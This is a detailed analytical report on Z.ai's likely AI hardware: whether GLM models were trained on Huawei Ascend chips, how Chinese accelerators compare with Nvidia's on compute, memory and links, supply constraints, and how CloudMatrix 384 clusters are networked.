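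Cambricon's revenue was more than three times as large, at 5.996 billion yuan. The company also announced same-day support for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump*. But Cambricon attributed its growth to financial and internet companies, and mentioned GLM only in a list of models it had adapted. The list also includes Qwen, whose developer, Alibaba, has its own chip company, so being listed doesn't show that a model's developer depends on Cambricon.

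T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to companies that develop competing models and need many of these chips themselves. Z.ai could still use the chips by renting cloud capacity. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Baidu had trained a model on more than 5,000 Kunlun chips by October 2025, but the model was its own. The adaptations are the only evidence for MetaX and Enflame. Enflame may be missing from the June list only because its software wasn't ready on launch day.

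### What Z.ai trained on Huawei's chips

The best-documented case is GLM-Image, an image generator that Z.ai released in January 2026. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-Image was the first top-tier multimodal model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Huawei's own account is slightly narrower. GLM-Image has two parts, an autoregressive model that generates a plan of the picture one token at a time and a diffusion decoder that turns the plan into a detailed image. MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026), the announcement from Huawei's AI framework, opens by describing the whole model as trained on the domestic system. A more specific passage credits Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore with everything from data preparation to large-scale training, but only for the autoregressive part.

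The decoder may also have been trained on Ascend. Huawei lists an operator that stabilizes the late stages of diffusion training, which the autoregressive part wouldn't need. The announcement does not specify where the decoder was trained.

Huawei also said the server's CPU was issuing operators one at a time, too slowly to keep the Ascend chips busy. Preparing several at once made training 20% faster, and letting the chips communicate while they calculated added another 10%. These gains are relative to Huawei's own starting point, and the announcement doesn't include the number of chips or the length of the run. GLM-Image therefore shows that Z.ai could train a competitive model on Ascend, but not that it could do so at the scale of its main language models.

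A much bolder claim is that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*, a blog post on Hugging Face, attributes this to Reuters. But the original sentence was that Z.ai had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". On Hacker News, the users cherryteastain and erwald argued over what this meant. Cherryteastain took "for inference" to describe what the chips were originally designed for, and concluded that Z.ai had now used them for training as well. The simpler reading is that the finished model runs on the chips.

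The technical report gives good reason to doubt the bolder claim. The evidence concerns reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. For each new token, GLM-5 uses an operator called top-k to select the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. The team found that versions of this operator written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could select different tokens from the same input. One copy of the model generates answers and another learns from them, so the two copies could end up using different tokens. Performance collapsed within a few training steps, and the team switched to a slower operator that always selects the same tokens from the same input.

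Ascend chips cannot run CUDA code, so at least some of this work ran on other hardware, most likely Nvidia's. Some Chinese makers, however, offer tools for translating CUDA programs to their own chips. The team also generated answers for reinforcement learning in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, while its Ascend deployment used 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

This evidence does not cover pre-training, the much longer stage in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The team referred to "GPUs" when describing this stage, but it also used that word for Chinese accelerators. The claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips is very probably false, but the company may have used them for part of the training. Even partial use would be a little surprising, because Z.ai and Huawei had publicized GLM-Image only a month earlier, and a flagship language model would have been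 a better advertisement.

Digital Today's *Z.ai unveils GLM-5.2 trained with only Huawei chips without Nvidia* makes the same claim about the next model. Tom's Hardware relied on this claim when it linked the data center to Huawei. But the launch statement for GLM-5.2 mentions domestic chips only for inference. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) praises the company's "joint hardware-software optimization" without mentioning Huawei or domestic chips. If GLM-5.2 were the first frontier language model trained without Nvidia chips, a city government promoting a local company would very likely have mentioned it.

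GLM-5.3 was built on GLM-5.2 and has the same uncertain history, so its release adds no evidence on this point. According to Constellation Research, Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvements over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stages after pre-training. The headline of an Eastmoney column describes a team of 150 people working in seclusion on a pipeline for training with Chinese chips. If that is accurate, training on these chips is a major engineering project for Z.ai.

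### Why Z.ai might want XCore Sigma

XCore Sigma grew out of the compiler laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, according to TMTPost (钛媒体). Its compilers translate a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. For instance, a compiler splits a large multiplication into blocks that fit in the chip's small internal memory, and merges some operators. While the program runs, the runtime allocates memory, queues operators and moves data. The inference engine sits above both, grouping users' requests into batches and assigning them to chips.

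This software becomes more valuable as a company uses more makes of chip. Suppose a model needs 200 operators and the company has five makes of chip. Engineers would have to write 1,000 versions by hand, and a new kind of model could require many more. With a good compiler, they describe each operator once and maintain five "back ends", the parts of the compiler that each handle one make of chip. They usually still tune the most important operators by hand, but the rest takes far less work.

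A company with a mixed fleet would therefore have a strong reason to buy XCore Sigma, but so would a company that used only Ascend. Chip generations from one maker can differ enough to need different code, and better compilers could make each of them faster. Z.ai also has to support its customers' machines, and Hu's commentary described the company's workload as scattered across customers' server rooms. Or Z.ai may mainly have wanted the engineers, whom the Chinese press text called one of the country's top teams in AI infrastructure.

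The purchase is also poor evidence that Z.ai can train one model across several makes of chip. Compilers make each chip faster, but they don't remove the communication and rounding problems of a mixed training run. However, Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained its Ling model on clusters that mixed Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips, according to Hugging Face.

### Z.ai's inquiries about its own chip

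In early July 2026, two weeks before the data center story, The Information reported that Z.ai was considering designing its own chip. It cited three people with direct knowledge of the plan. Two of them said Z.ai had made preliminary inquiries with Chinese chip design houses about a processor optimized for its models but had not chosen a designer.

The project would take more than two years, according to the summary of that story in iFeng's *DeepSeek、智谱曝光自研芯片* (2026). Hu similarly did not expect Z.ai to have a custom chip at scale before 2028. This rules out a Z.ai-designed chip for the gigawatt site.

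Z.ai had an obvious financial motive, since computing accounted for 70.7% of its research and development spending in 2025 and cost more than the company's entire revenue. A chip built for one family of models can leave out circuits that those models don't need, which makes it cheaper to run. But Hu pointed out that the design fixes one way of computing for at least two years, while the models keep changing. In August, according to vLLM, GLM-5.3-Flash became the first GLM model to combine sparse attention with linear attention, a method that avoids comparing every pair of tokens. A chip designed around GLM-5.2 in July might already have been a poor match for the new model.

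Hu also doubted that nine adaptations had prepared Z.ai for chip design. Engineers who adapt a model look for what different chips have in common, while designers of a custom chip specialize it for one purpose. Hu suspected that Z.ai wanted the publicity as much as the chip, since its shares rose by up to 9.9% on the day of the report.

### Huawei, or several suppliers?

Z.ai as a whole probably uses chips from several suppliers, with Huawei the largest. According to iFeng's summary of The Information's story, Z.ai mainly uses Huawei chips, along with other Chinese chips and some from Nvidia. This is the only account that ranks the suppliers. It fits the technical evidence and Huawei's share of China's AI chip sales, which the same article puts at about half. It is harder to tell which chips are in the gigawatt site.

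The case for Huawei is that a company filling a large training site would want chips its engineers already know. Z.ai gained experience training on Huawei's Ascend chips with GLM-Image, and the GLM-5 team had already written operators for them. Huawei also sells complete supernodes, so the owner of a new data center could order the chips together with the network that connects them.

However, Z.ai may not have been free to choose its chips. If it rents the site, the owner may have ordered them before Z.ai became a tenant, and may have bought whatever it could get. Huawei also has many other customers, including DeepSeek, so Z.ai's plans for the Ascend 950 don't guarantee it a supply. According to the iFeng summary, adapting software to Huawei chips remained a challenge, which was one reason for Z.ai to consider designing its own.

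The main evidence for several chip makers is Z.ai's GLM-5.2 launch statement, which said that the online service relied on multiple domestic computing platforms, not only that the model was compatible with them. LatePost also named three makers for the inference cluster, and management complained about mismatched chips, both of which are consistent with using several suppliers. When chips are scarce, buying from several makers is also the quickest way to fill a very large site.

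But a company can have a mixed fleet without mixing chips in any one building. An operator with several makes has good reason to keep them apart for training, which the July reports mostly gave as the site's purpose. "Multiple platforms" could also describe very different proportions, from a fleet that is 95% Ascend to one divided equally among eight makers.

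## How the candidate chips compare with Nvidia's, chip by chip

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has 31% of the peak computing speed and 40% of the peak memory bandwidth of an Nvidia B200. The table compares peak figures for the chips that could have been at Z.ai's site by July 2026 or soon after with those for competing Nvidia chips. One TFLOPS is a trillion operations a second, and a petaflops is 1,000 TFLOPS.

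V marks a vendor's specification (sometimes reported secondhand), F a figure from a stock-exchange filing, E an outside estimate or press report, and C a calculation from other figures. Where a cell is blank, the maker may still have published a figure.

| Chip | Dense BF16 / FP8 (TFLOPS) | Memory | Scale-up link, both directions (GB/s) | Power (W) | Process | First shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
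| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 400 (E) / none (V) | 64 GB (E) | | | | |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 (V) / none (V) | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s (V) | 784 (V) | | 7 nm, SMIC or TSMC (E) | Early 2025 (V) |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 425–486 / 804–919 (V) | 112–128 GB, 1.4–1.6 TB/s (V) | 2,016 (V) | under 600 (V) | SMIC N+3 (E) | March 2026 (V) |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 425–547 / 804–1,034 (V) | 96–144 GB, 4.0 TB/s (V) | up to 2,016 (V) | | SMIC N+3 (E) | Second half of 2026 (V) |
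| T-Head PPU | 119, precision not stated (C) | 96 GB (E) | 700 (E) | | 7 nm (E) | By September 2025 (E) |
| Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin and Moore Threads training chips | | | | | | |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (F) / 296 (C) | 96 GB, 4.0 TB/s (F) | 900 (F) | 400 (F) | | |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 (F) / 1,979 (V) | 80 GB, 3.35 TB/s (F) | 900 (F) | 700 (F) | | 2022 (E) |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 (F) / 1,979 (C) | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s (F) | 900 (F) | 700 (F) | | |
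| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 (V) / 5,000 (C) | 192 GB, 8.0 TB/s (V) | 1,800 (V) | | | Late 2024 (E) |
| Nvidia Rubin | FP8 about 16,600 (C) | 22 TB/s (V) | 3,600 (V) | | TSMC N3P (E) | Second half of 2026 (E) |

The detailed Ascend 950 figures come from Huawei's white paper, which Lockwood transcribed in online notes on the Ascend line. The figures marked F come from the chip designer Enflame's 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's questions about its planned listing. Enflame took them from Nvidia's website. It gave no numbers for its own two current chips in the same table, and wrote only that they were at a leading level among domestic chips.

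Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists the 910C at 780 TFLOPS. This is consistent with Huawei's own figures. In his 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu put a supernode of 384 chips at 300 petaflops, or 781 TFLOPS each. The T-Head figures are less certain because they come from Chinese state television's coverage of a data center, as described in TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025).

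### The newer Ascend chips are weaker in BF16

Huawei builds two chips around the Ascend 950 die. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for training and decoding. Xu announced both at 1 petaflops, which is an FP8 figure. In BF16, the best grade of the 950DT reaches 547 TFLOPS, 30% less than the 910C it succeeds.

The 910C doesn't support FP8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The best 950DT would therefore do about a third more arithmetic than a 910C for a company that trains in FP8, but less for one that trains in BF16.

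The research group Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip and rates it at about half an H100. It rates the 910C higher, at 79% of an H100, but the two ratings use different number formats. Epoch compares the 950 with the H100 in FP8, and the 910C with the H100 in FP16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as BF16. If Z.ai's site contains 910Cs, its chips may be older than the 950 but no weaker.

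The 950DT that customers can order is also weaker than the best version in the white paper. Huawei rates its Atlas 650E server, which holds eight of the chips, at 3.40 petaflops in BF16, or 425 TFLOPS per chip. It rates a 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet at 31.1 petaflops, or 486 TFLOPS per chip. These figures match the white paper's grades with 28 and 32 working cores; the top grade has 36. Both products have 96 GB of memory per chip, although Xu had announced 144 GB.

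Huawei also lists less link bandwidth per chip in its systems than it advertises for the chip itself. Each 950 has 18 ports of 112 GB/s, which add up to the advertised 2 TB/s. Huawei lists 784 GB/s per chip in the eight-chip server, equal to one port for each of the seven other chips, and 1,680 GB/s in the cabinet, equal to 15 ports.

The 950DT, like the supernode built from it, probably came too late for the part of Z.ai's site that was running on 20 July. Xu had scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter of 2026. WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported an earlier date, but August was still after the site opened. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) described Huawei's first public display of a working 950 supernode, at the Shanghai conference in July. A card with the 950PR had been on sale since March.

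### How the gap changes with the task

In training, as in prefill, the chip uses each weight it reads on many tokens, so arithmetic speed usually limits performance, although the links between chips matter too. In decoding, memory bandwidth is usually the limit. The gap between two chips therefore depends on the task.

The weights of a hypothetical 20-billion-weight model, stored at two bytes each, take up 40 GB, so the model fits on either a 910C or a B200. This example assumes all the weights are used for every token and ignores attention.

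Processing a prompt is compute-bound. At two operations per weight per token, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 20 billion × 10,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations.

- Ascend 910C: 4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 7.8 × 10¹⁴ per second = 0.51 seconds
- B200: 4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per second = 0.16 seconds

The B200 is 3.2 times as fast as the 910C. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* similarly estimates that a 910C has a third of the performance of a chip from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200.

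**A memory-bound step.** Generating one token for one user means reading 40 GB of weights.

- Ascend 910C: 40 GB ÷ 3,200 GB per second = 12.5 milliseconds
- B200: 40 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 5 milliseconds

For that token, the B200 is only 2.5 times as fast as the 910C. The arithmetic would take the 910C about 0.05 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle for almost the whole step while the chip reads from memory.

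A chip spends less time waiting for memory when it serves more users with each read of the weights. With two-byte weights, arithmetic and reading take equally long when the number of users equals peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth, which is about 240 for the 910C and 310 for the B200. Above those numbers, the B200's advantage moves back toward 3.2 times. Long conversations keep it closer to 2.5 times because the chip also has to read every user's KV cache.

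Whether the 910C is better than the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under export controls, depends on the task. The 910C has 5.3 times the H20's processing power but only 80% of its memory bandwidth. It should therefore be much better for training, while the H20 could produce tokens slightly faster for a single user. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* found that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. The H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast.

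Link bandwidth is a smaller weakness for Huawei. The 910C has about 1 GB/s of it for each TFLOPS of BF16 arithmetic, and the 950DT in the Atlas 950 cabinet has about 3.5, compared with 0.7 for the B200. Both Huawei chips are therefore less likely than a B200 to sit idle for lack of link bandwidth, at least when exchanging data with nearby chips, but each does much less arithmetic per second.

Epoch assumed that a B300, a later Blackwell chip, costs about $40,000 and guessed that a 950DT costs about $20,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. Z.ai's claim that domestic chips match imported ones on cost per token is therefore plausible for decoding, even though no Chinese chip in the table matches a B200.

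Enflame described a similar split in its filing. Domestic chips made up about 41% of the roughly 4 million accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and customers used them mainly for inference. Enflame wrote that foreign makers still dominated the pre-training of models with a trillion weights, which it said requires high throughput, fast links, mature software and very low failure rates all at once.

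Software also affects how much of its peak performance a chip reaches. The 910C has 79% of an H100's BF16 throughput and 96% of its memory bandwidth, but DeepSeek researchers put its inference performance at 60% of the H100's. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports a much more favorable result for the 950DT against Nvidia's GB300, but the two chips ran different models.

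### Errors that distort the comparison

Many published gaps between Huawei and Nvidia chips are calculated correctly but from figures that aren't comparable. Epoch gives Nvidia's B300 almost seven times the throughput of Huawei's 950 in FP4, at 13.5 petaflops against 2. That ratio is fair for FP4 inference but too large for BF16 training, where a B200 has 4.6 times the throughput of the best 950DT and 3.2 times that of a 910C. In FP8 training, the B200's throughput doubles and the 910C's stays the same, so the B200 has 6.4 times the throughput of the 910C. Comparing a sparse Nvidia figure with a dense Chinese one would double any of these gaps.

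A correct ratio can also be reported next to a figure for the wrong precision. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gives the FP4 rating of Huawei's 950PR card, 1.56 petaflops, followed by Huawei's claim of 2.87 times the performance of an H20. That claim matches the ratio of the two chips' BF16 rates, 425 and 148 TFLOPS. Huawei most likely compared the chips at BF16, and the claim was then attached to the FP4 figure.

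TrendForce reported that the 950PR has 1.16 times the H20's memory capacity and uses about 1.5 times as much power. Its memory bandwidth, however, is only 35% of the H20's. The 950PR should be faster than an H20 at processing a long prompt but much slower at writing the answer.

Another error is to count dies for one company's chips and packages for the other's, when each package has two dies. Nvidia first named its Rubin rack NVL144, after its number of dies, and later renamed it NVL72, after its number of packages. Xu said Huawei's planned 8,192-chip supernode would have 56.8 times as many chips as the NVL144. But the Ascend 950 also has two compute dies, so Xu was comparing Huawei's packages with Nvidia's dies. Counting packages on both sides gives a ratio of 114.

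The same choice changes how powerful each Nvidia chip appears. Xu said the Huawei supernode delivers 8,000 petaflops in FP8 and has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's rack. If both figures are FP8, the rack delivers about 1,190 petaflops. Dividing that by 72 gives 16.6 petaflops per Rubin package, the figure in the table, while dividing by 144 gives half as much.

Differences in how dies are counted may also explain a disagreement about the 910C's performance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that Huawei had cut the 910C's specifications to match the 910B's, at about 400 TFLOPS. Huawei's supernode figures imply 781 TFLOPS per package. Each package has two dies, or about 390 TFLOPS per die, so the accounts would nearly agree if CSET's figure describes a single die.

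Link speeds, too, are comparable only if they are measured the same way. Nvidia's 900 GB/s for the H100 is the total for both directions, while Epoch's 900 GB/s for Blackwell is for one direction, so Blackwell's link is twice as fast.

The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* equated the 910C with the H800 in raw arithmetic. The H800 is a version of the H100 for China with slower links but the same BF16 rate, so this comparison overstates the 910C by about a quarter.

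### How lithography and memory supply limit the chips

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. So SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, has to print the finest patterns in several exposures on older machines, which is slower, more expensive and more prone to error.

According to Epoch, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Xu acknowledged in the keynote that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for "a relatively long time".

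Huawei could make up for lower density with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch's example, a process that makes 70% of small phone chips (137 square millimeters) without a defect would manage only 12% for dies of 800 square millimeters.

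The same formula may explain why Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, 18% of the larger dies would be free of defects, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. More small dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about 3.3 times as many good ones. SMIC's actual defect rate may be different, but smaller dies would still have a higher yield. Huawei probably sells 28-core and 32-core versions because it can switch off faulty cores and still use the die.

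A 950 has about half the logic area of a Blackwell package, which contains two dies, each near the maximum printable size of about 850 square millimeters. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for nearly half of the B200's 4.6-fold lead in BF16 performance. Transistor density, clock speed and design are among the likely reasons for the rest.

According to Epoch, memory supply is the tighter limit on how many chips Huawei can build in 2026. The 910C uses eight stacks of HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has only begun to produce HBM in volume.

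The two versions of Huawei's 950, the 950PR and the 950DT, use different memory. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the kind used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM. The full 950PR has as much memory as a 910C but reads it at half the speed. Huawei reserves its faster memory for the 950DT, and a memory shortage may be why the products on sale have 96 GB instead of 144 GB.

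Epoch estimated Huawei's output for 2026 at 1.5 million chips:

- 750,000 950PRs
- 430,000 910Cs, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 320,000 950DTs, a quarter of them with smuggled HBM

Epoch calls the smuggling figures highly speculative. If the overall mix is roughly right, half of Huawei's new chips are good at prefill and poor at decoding. That mix would suit an operator that runs prefill and decoding on separate pools of chips, as Z.ai does.

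The "Chinese-made" chips at the gigawatt site may contain foreign parts. Epoch cites a teardown that found TSMC logic dies and Samsung or SK Hynix memory in a 910C. Lockwood lists SMIC as the maker of the logic dies. Both could be right about different batches. If the site uses 910Cs, many of them probably contain Taiwanese silicon, Korean memory or both, and Bloomberg's source would have been using "Chinese-made" loosely.

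### What the Xining data center implies about other Chinese chips

A China Unicom data center in Xining, western China, gives a rough check on chips whose makers publish less data than Huawei does. In September 2025 it had a rated capacity of 3,579 petaflops from nearly 23,000 domestic chips, according to Kaohoon International's *China Unicom Powers Xining Data Center with Alibaba’s Domestic AI Chips*. That is about 156 TFLOPS per chip, or a fifth of a 910C's BF16 rate. The report doesn't specify the precision, and the capacity is a sum of rated figures, not a measurement.

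T-Head supplied about 72% of the chips. TrendForce reported 16,384 T-Head cards with a combined 1,945 petaflops, which is 119 TFLOPS per card. If this is a BF16 figure, a T-Head card has about 80% of the H20's arithmetic throughput. If it is an 8-bit figure, the card's BF16 throughput is probably about 60 TFLOPS, or 40% of the H20's.

The state television table reportedly showed the T-Head chip ahead of Nvidia's A800 on key measures, with TrendForce citing memory capacity and link speed as examples. In arithmetic, the T-Head chip's 119 TFLOPS would be far below the 312 TFLOPS of the A100, from which Nvidia derived the A800.

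Subtracting T-Head's share leaves about 1,630 petaflops for roughly 6,400 chips from other makers, including MetaX and Biren. These chips average about 250 teraflops each, twice the T-Head figure but a third of a 910C's rating, assuming the ratings all use 16-bit precision.

Z.ai reportedly has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips, and these differences mean that their computing power depends on which chips they use. Ten thousand 910Cs would have a combined peak of 7,800 petaflops in BF16, while ten thousand chips with the Xining average would have about 1,560.

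## How clusters of 10,000 Chinese chips are connected

Z.ai has not disclosed the network design for its site. It could resemble one of several designs that other companies have published, of which Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the most thoroughly documented.

### What the chips send to one another

Z.ai's recent GLM models are mixture-of-experts models, meaning that each token uses only a few of their experts. They are far too big to train on one chip, so engineers divide the work in four ways, often all at once:

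- Tensor parallelism splits each large multiplication over several chips, which combine their partial results in every layer.
- Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. Each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back again.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. Each group passes its results to the next.
- Data parallelism gives each copy of the model different text. The copies average their weight adjustments once per step.

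A rough calculation shows which traffic needs the fast links. A hypothetical model has 700 billion weights, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and has 60 expert layers. It trains on 10,368 Ascend 910Cs, and each chip handles 6,000 tokens per step. Each token is represented by a list of 7,168 numbers and goes to eight experts per layer. Both figures are the same as in DeepSeek-R1, the model Huawei used as its example in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

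At two bytes per number, sending one token to eight experts takes 115 kilobytes. The experts return their results, and both transfers happen again when the chips calculate the weight adjustments. Over 60 layers, this adds up to 27.5 megabytes per token, or 165 gigabytes per chip in each training step.

Data parallelism requires sending much less data between chips. If each group of 384 chips holds one copy of the model, each chip has about 1.8 billion weights, and the adjustments to those weights take up 3.6 gigabytes. To average them with the adjustments from the other copies, each chip sends roughly twice that amount, or about 7 gigabytes.

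| Traffic per chip in each step | Over the 910C's scale-up link (392 GB/s) | Over its scale-out link (50 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert parallelism, 165 GB | 0.4 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Data parallelism, 7 GB | 0.02 seconds | 0.14 seconds |

The arithmetic for the step would take about 4.6 seconds at an MFU of 40%. Expert traffic on the scale-out network could therefore make the step more than 50% longer, unless engineers overlapped it with the arithmetic. Data-parallel traffic would add little time on either network.

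Tensor parallelism also produces heavy traffic, but it involves few chips at a time. Lockwood notes in *networking for LLM training* that it can account for at least 75% of the traffic in a large training cluster while connecting fewer than 0.04% of the pairs of processors. Expert traffic involves many more pairs, because any token may need any expert. In conventional clusters, engineers often have to keep both kinds of traffic inside one server, which usually has eight chips. A supernode lets them spread a model's experts over hundreds of chips. Pipeline and data-parallel traffic are light enough to cross between supernodes.

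### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

A CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs, spread across 48 servers. Twelve racks hold four servers each, and another four racks hold only network switches.

Huawei calls the scale-up network the Unified Bus, or UB. It has two layers of switches. Every server contains eight accelerators, four CPUs and seven first-layer switch chips. The second layer has 112 switch chips in seven groups of 16, one group for each first-layer switch chip in a server. Data going from one server to another passes through a first-layer switch, any one of the 16 second-layer switches in the matching group, and a first-layer switch in the destination server.

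Each first-layer switch chip has 16 uplinks of 28 GB/s, so the seven of them can send 3,136 GB/s out of the server. This equals the combined link bandwidth of eight accelerators at 392 GB/s each (all these figures are for one direction). The network is therefore non-blocking, meaning that all the accelerators can send data to other servers at full speed at the same time. The server's CPUs can add up to 640 GB/s, so the network isn't quite non-blocking if they're all sending data too.

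In Huawei's tests, reads between servers reached 98% of the bandwidth of reads within a server, although small transfers took 1.9 microseconds instead of 1.2. Software can therefore place work on almost any chip in the supernode, largely regardless of which server the chip is in. Chips can also read the memory attached to any CPU, so an operator can keep the KV caches of old conversations there.

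Each second-layer switch chip has 48 ports and needs one for each server, so this design is limited to 48 servers, or 384 chips, unless it adds another layer of switches or uses switch chips with more ports. Smaller versions with 192 or 288 chips would also use every switch port, while one with 256 would leave 11% of them idle.

All the links between servers are optical because the machine is too spread out for copper cables to work at these speeds. Tom's Hardware counts 6,912 optical modules rated at 800 gigabits per second, which convert electrical signals to light and back. BestHub gives the same count but rates the modules at 400 gigabits per second, and assigns 5,376 of them to the scale-up network.

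The lower speed is more likely to be right. According to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme*, each server has 56 optical ports for the scale-up network and eight for the scale-out network. With 48 servers and a module at both ends of every cable, 56 ports per server gives exactly 5,376 modules. At 800 gigabits per second, those ports would have nearly twice the bandwidth given in Huawei's paper.

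The other 1,536 modules work out to four per accelerator. A scale-out network with two layers of switches needs four because each accelerator's share includes one cable to the first layer and one from there to the second, each with a module at both ends. The count therefore seems to include a scale-out network that already has two layers.

Each 910C has 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) of scale-out bandwidth, about an eighth of what it has inside the supernode. The scale-out network uses RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which lets a chip in one machine read or write the memory of another without involving the CPUs. A third network connects the servers to storage, management software and external networks.

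The scale-out network can connect different kinds of machines. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes extending it to other supernodes and to servers with Huawei's older 910B chips. Huawei's xDeepServe team runs prefill on both generations but runs decoding, which needs the faster links, only on the 910C. The system also serves GLM models as a service that Huawei sells, so GLM already runs on this hardware.

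Large supernodes help most with decoding. Huawei's setup for DeepSeek-R1 uses 16 chips for each prefill group but 160 for each decode group, with one expert on each of the decode group's 320 dies. During decoding, a die that holds only one expert reads few weights for each token and has more memory left for users' conversations. However, hundreds of dies have to exchange data in every layer, which would be too slow over an ordinary scale-out network.

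Using switches also limits the damage from a failed chip. Shou (2025) points out that when chips are connected in a ring, one failure breaks the ring into a line and reduces bandwidth for the neighbors. Google's TPUv4 supernodes contain the damage better, but a fault can still affect a whole block of 64 chips. When a chip fails in CloudMatrix, the others can still reach one another through the switches.

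### Larger supernodes, shown and deployed

Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, should hold up to 8,192 chips. At 64 chips per cabinet, that would take 128 cabinets, plus any for switches. A 10,000-chip cluster would need 27 CloudMatrix units but only two of these supernodes, and the second would be mostly empty.

Enlarging the CloudMatrix network to this size would be expensive. Huawei's *UB-Mesh* (2025) says that increasing the bandwidth of a conventional network of switches 10 to 100 times would increase its cost by the same factor. It proposes a hierarchy of full meshes instead, in which nearby chips have direct links to one another. The eight-chip server for the Ascend 950, where each chip has one port for each of the other seven, looks like the smallest unit of such a mesh.

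Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, exhibited its Dawning 8000 at the July conference in Shanghai where Huawei showed the Atlas 950. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called the Dawning 8000 the country's first domestically produced "100,000-card AI supercluster" (a card is roughly one accelerator). The exhibit was a wall of racks, but 100,000 chips would fill more than 1,500 racks at 64 chips per rack, so the number must refer to what the design can support or to a system somewhere else.

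Moore Threads' supernode is the MTT C256. If it has 256 chips, as the name suggests, a 10,000-chip cluster would need 40 of them. Two of the company's executives spoke to China Daily about supernodes, but neither described a working installation. Lenovo promoted a server design that accepts chips from several makers, in groups of 8 or 16 or in supernodes. It might appeal to a data center owner who has to buy whatever chips are available.

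CloudMatrix had been in commercial use since 2025, so the part of Z.ai's site that was running by 20 July is more likely to resemble it than these newer systems.

In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the state-owned carrier China Telecom opened a data center in Shaoguan, in southern China, with 10,000 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips. *Alibaba and China Telecom Launch Data Center with 10,000 Zhenwu AI Chips* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the data center is for both training and inference and supports models with hundreds of billions of weights, but it doesn't describe how the chips are connected or whether they all work on one job. A model of that size fits on a few dozen chips, so supporting one doesn't show that all 10,000 work together.

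### Nvidia's racks for comparison

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The chips are close enough together for copper cables, so the scale-up network needs no optical modules.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip, one direction | 392 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth per chip, one direction | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
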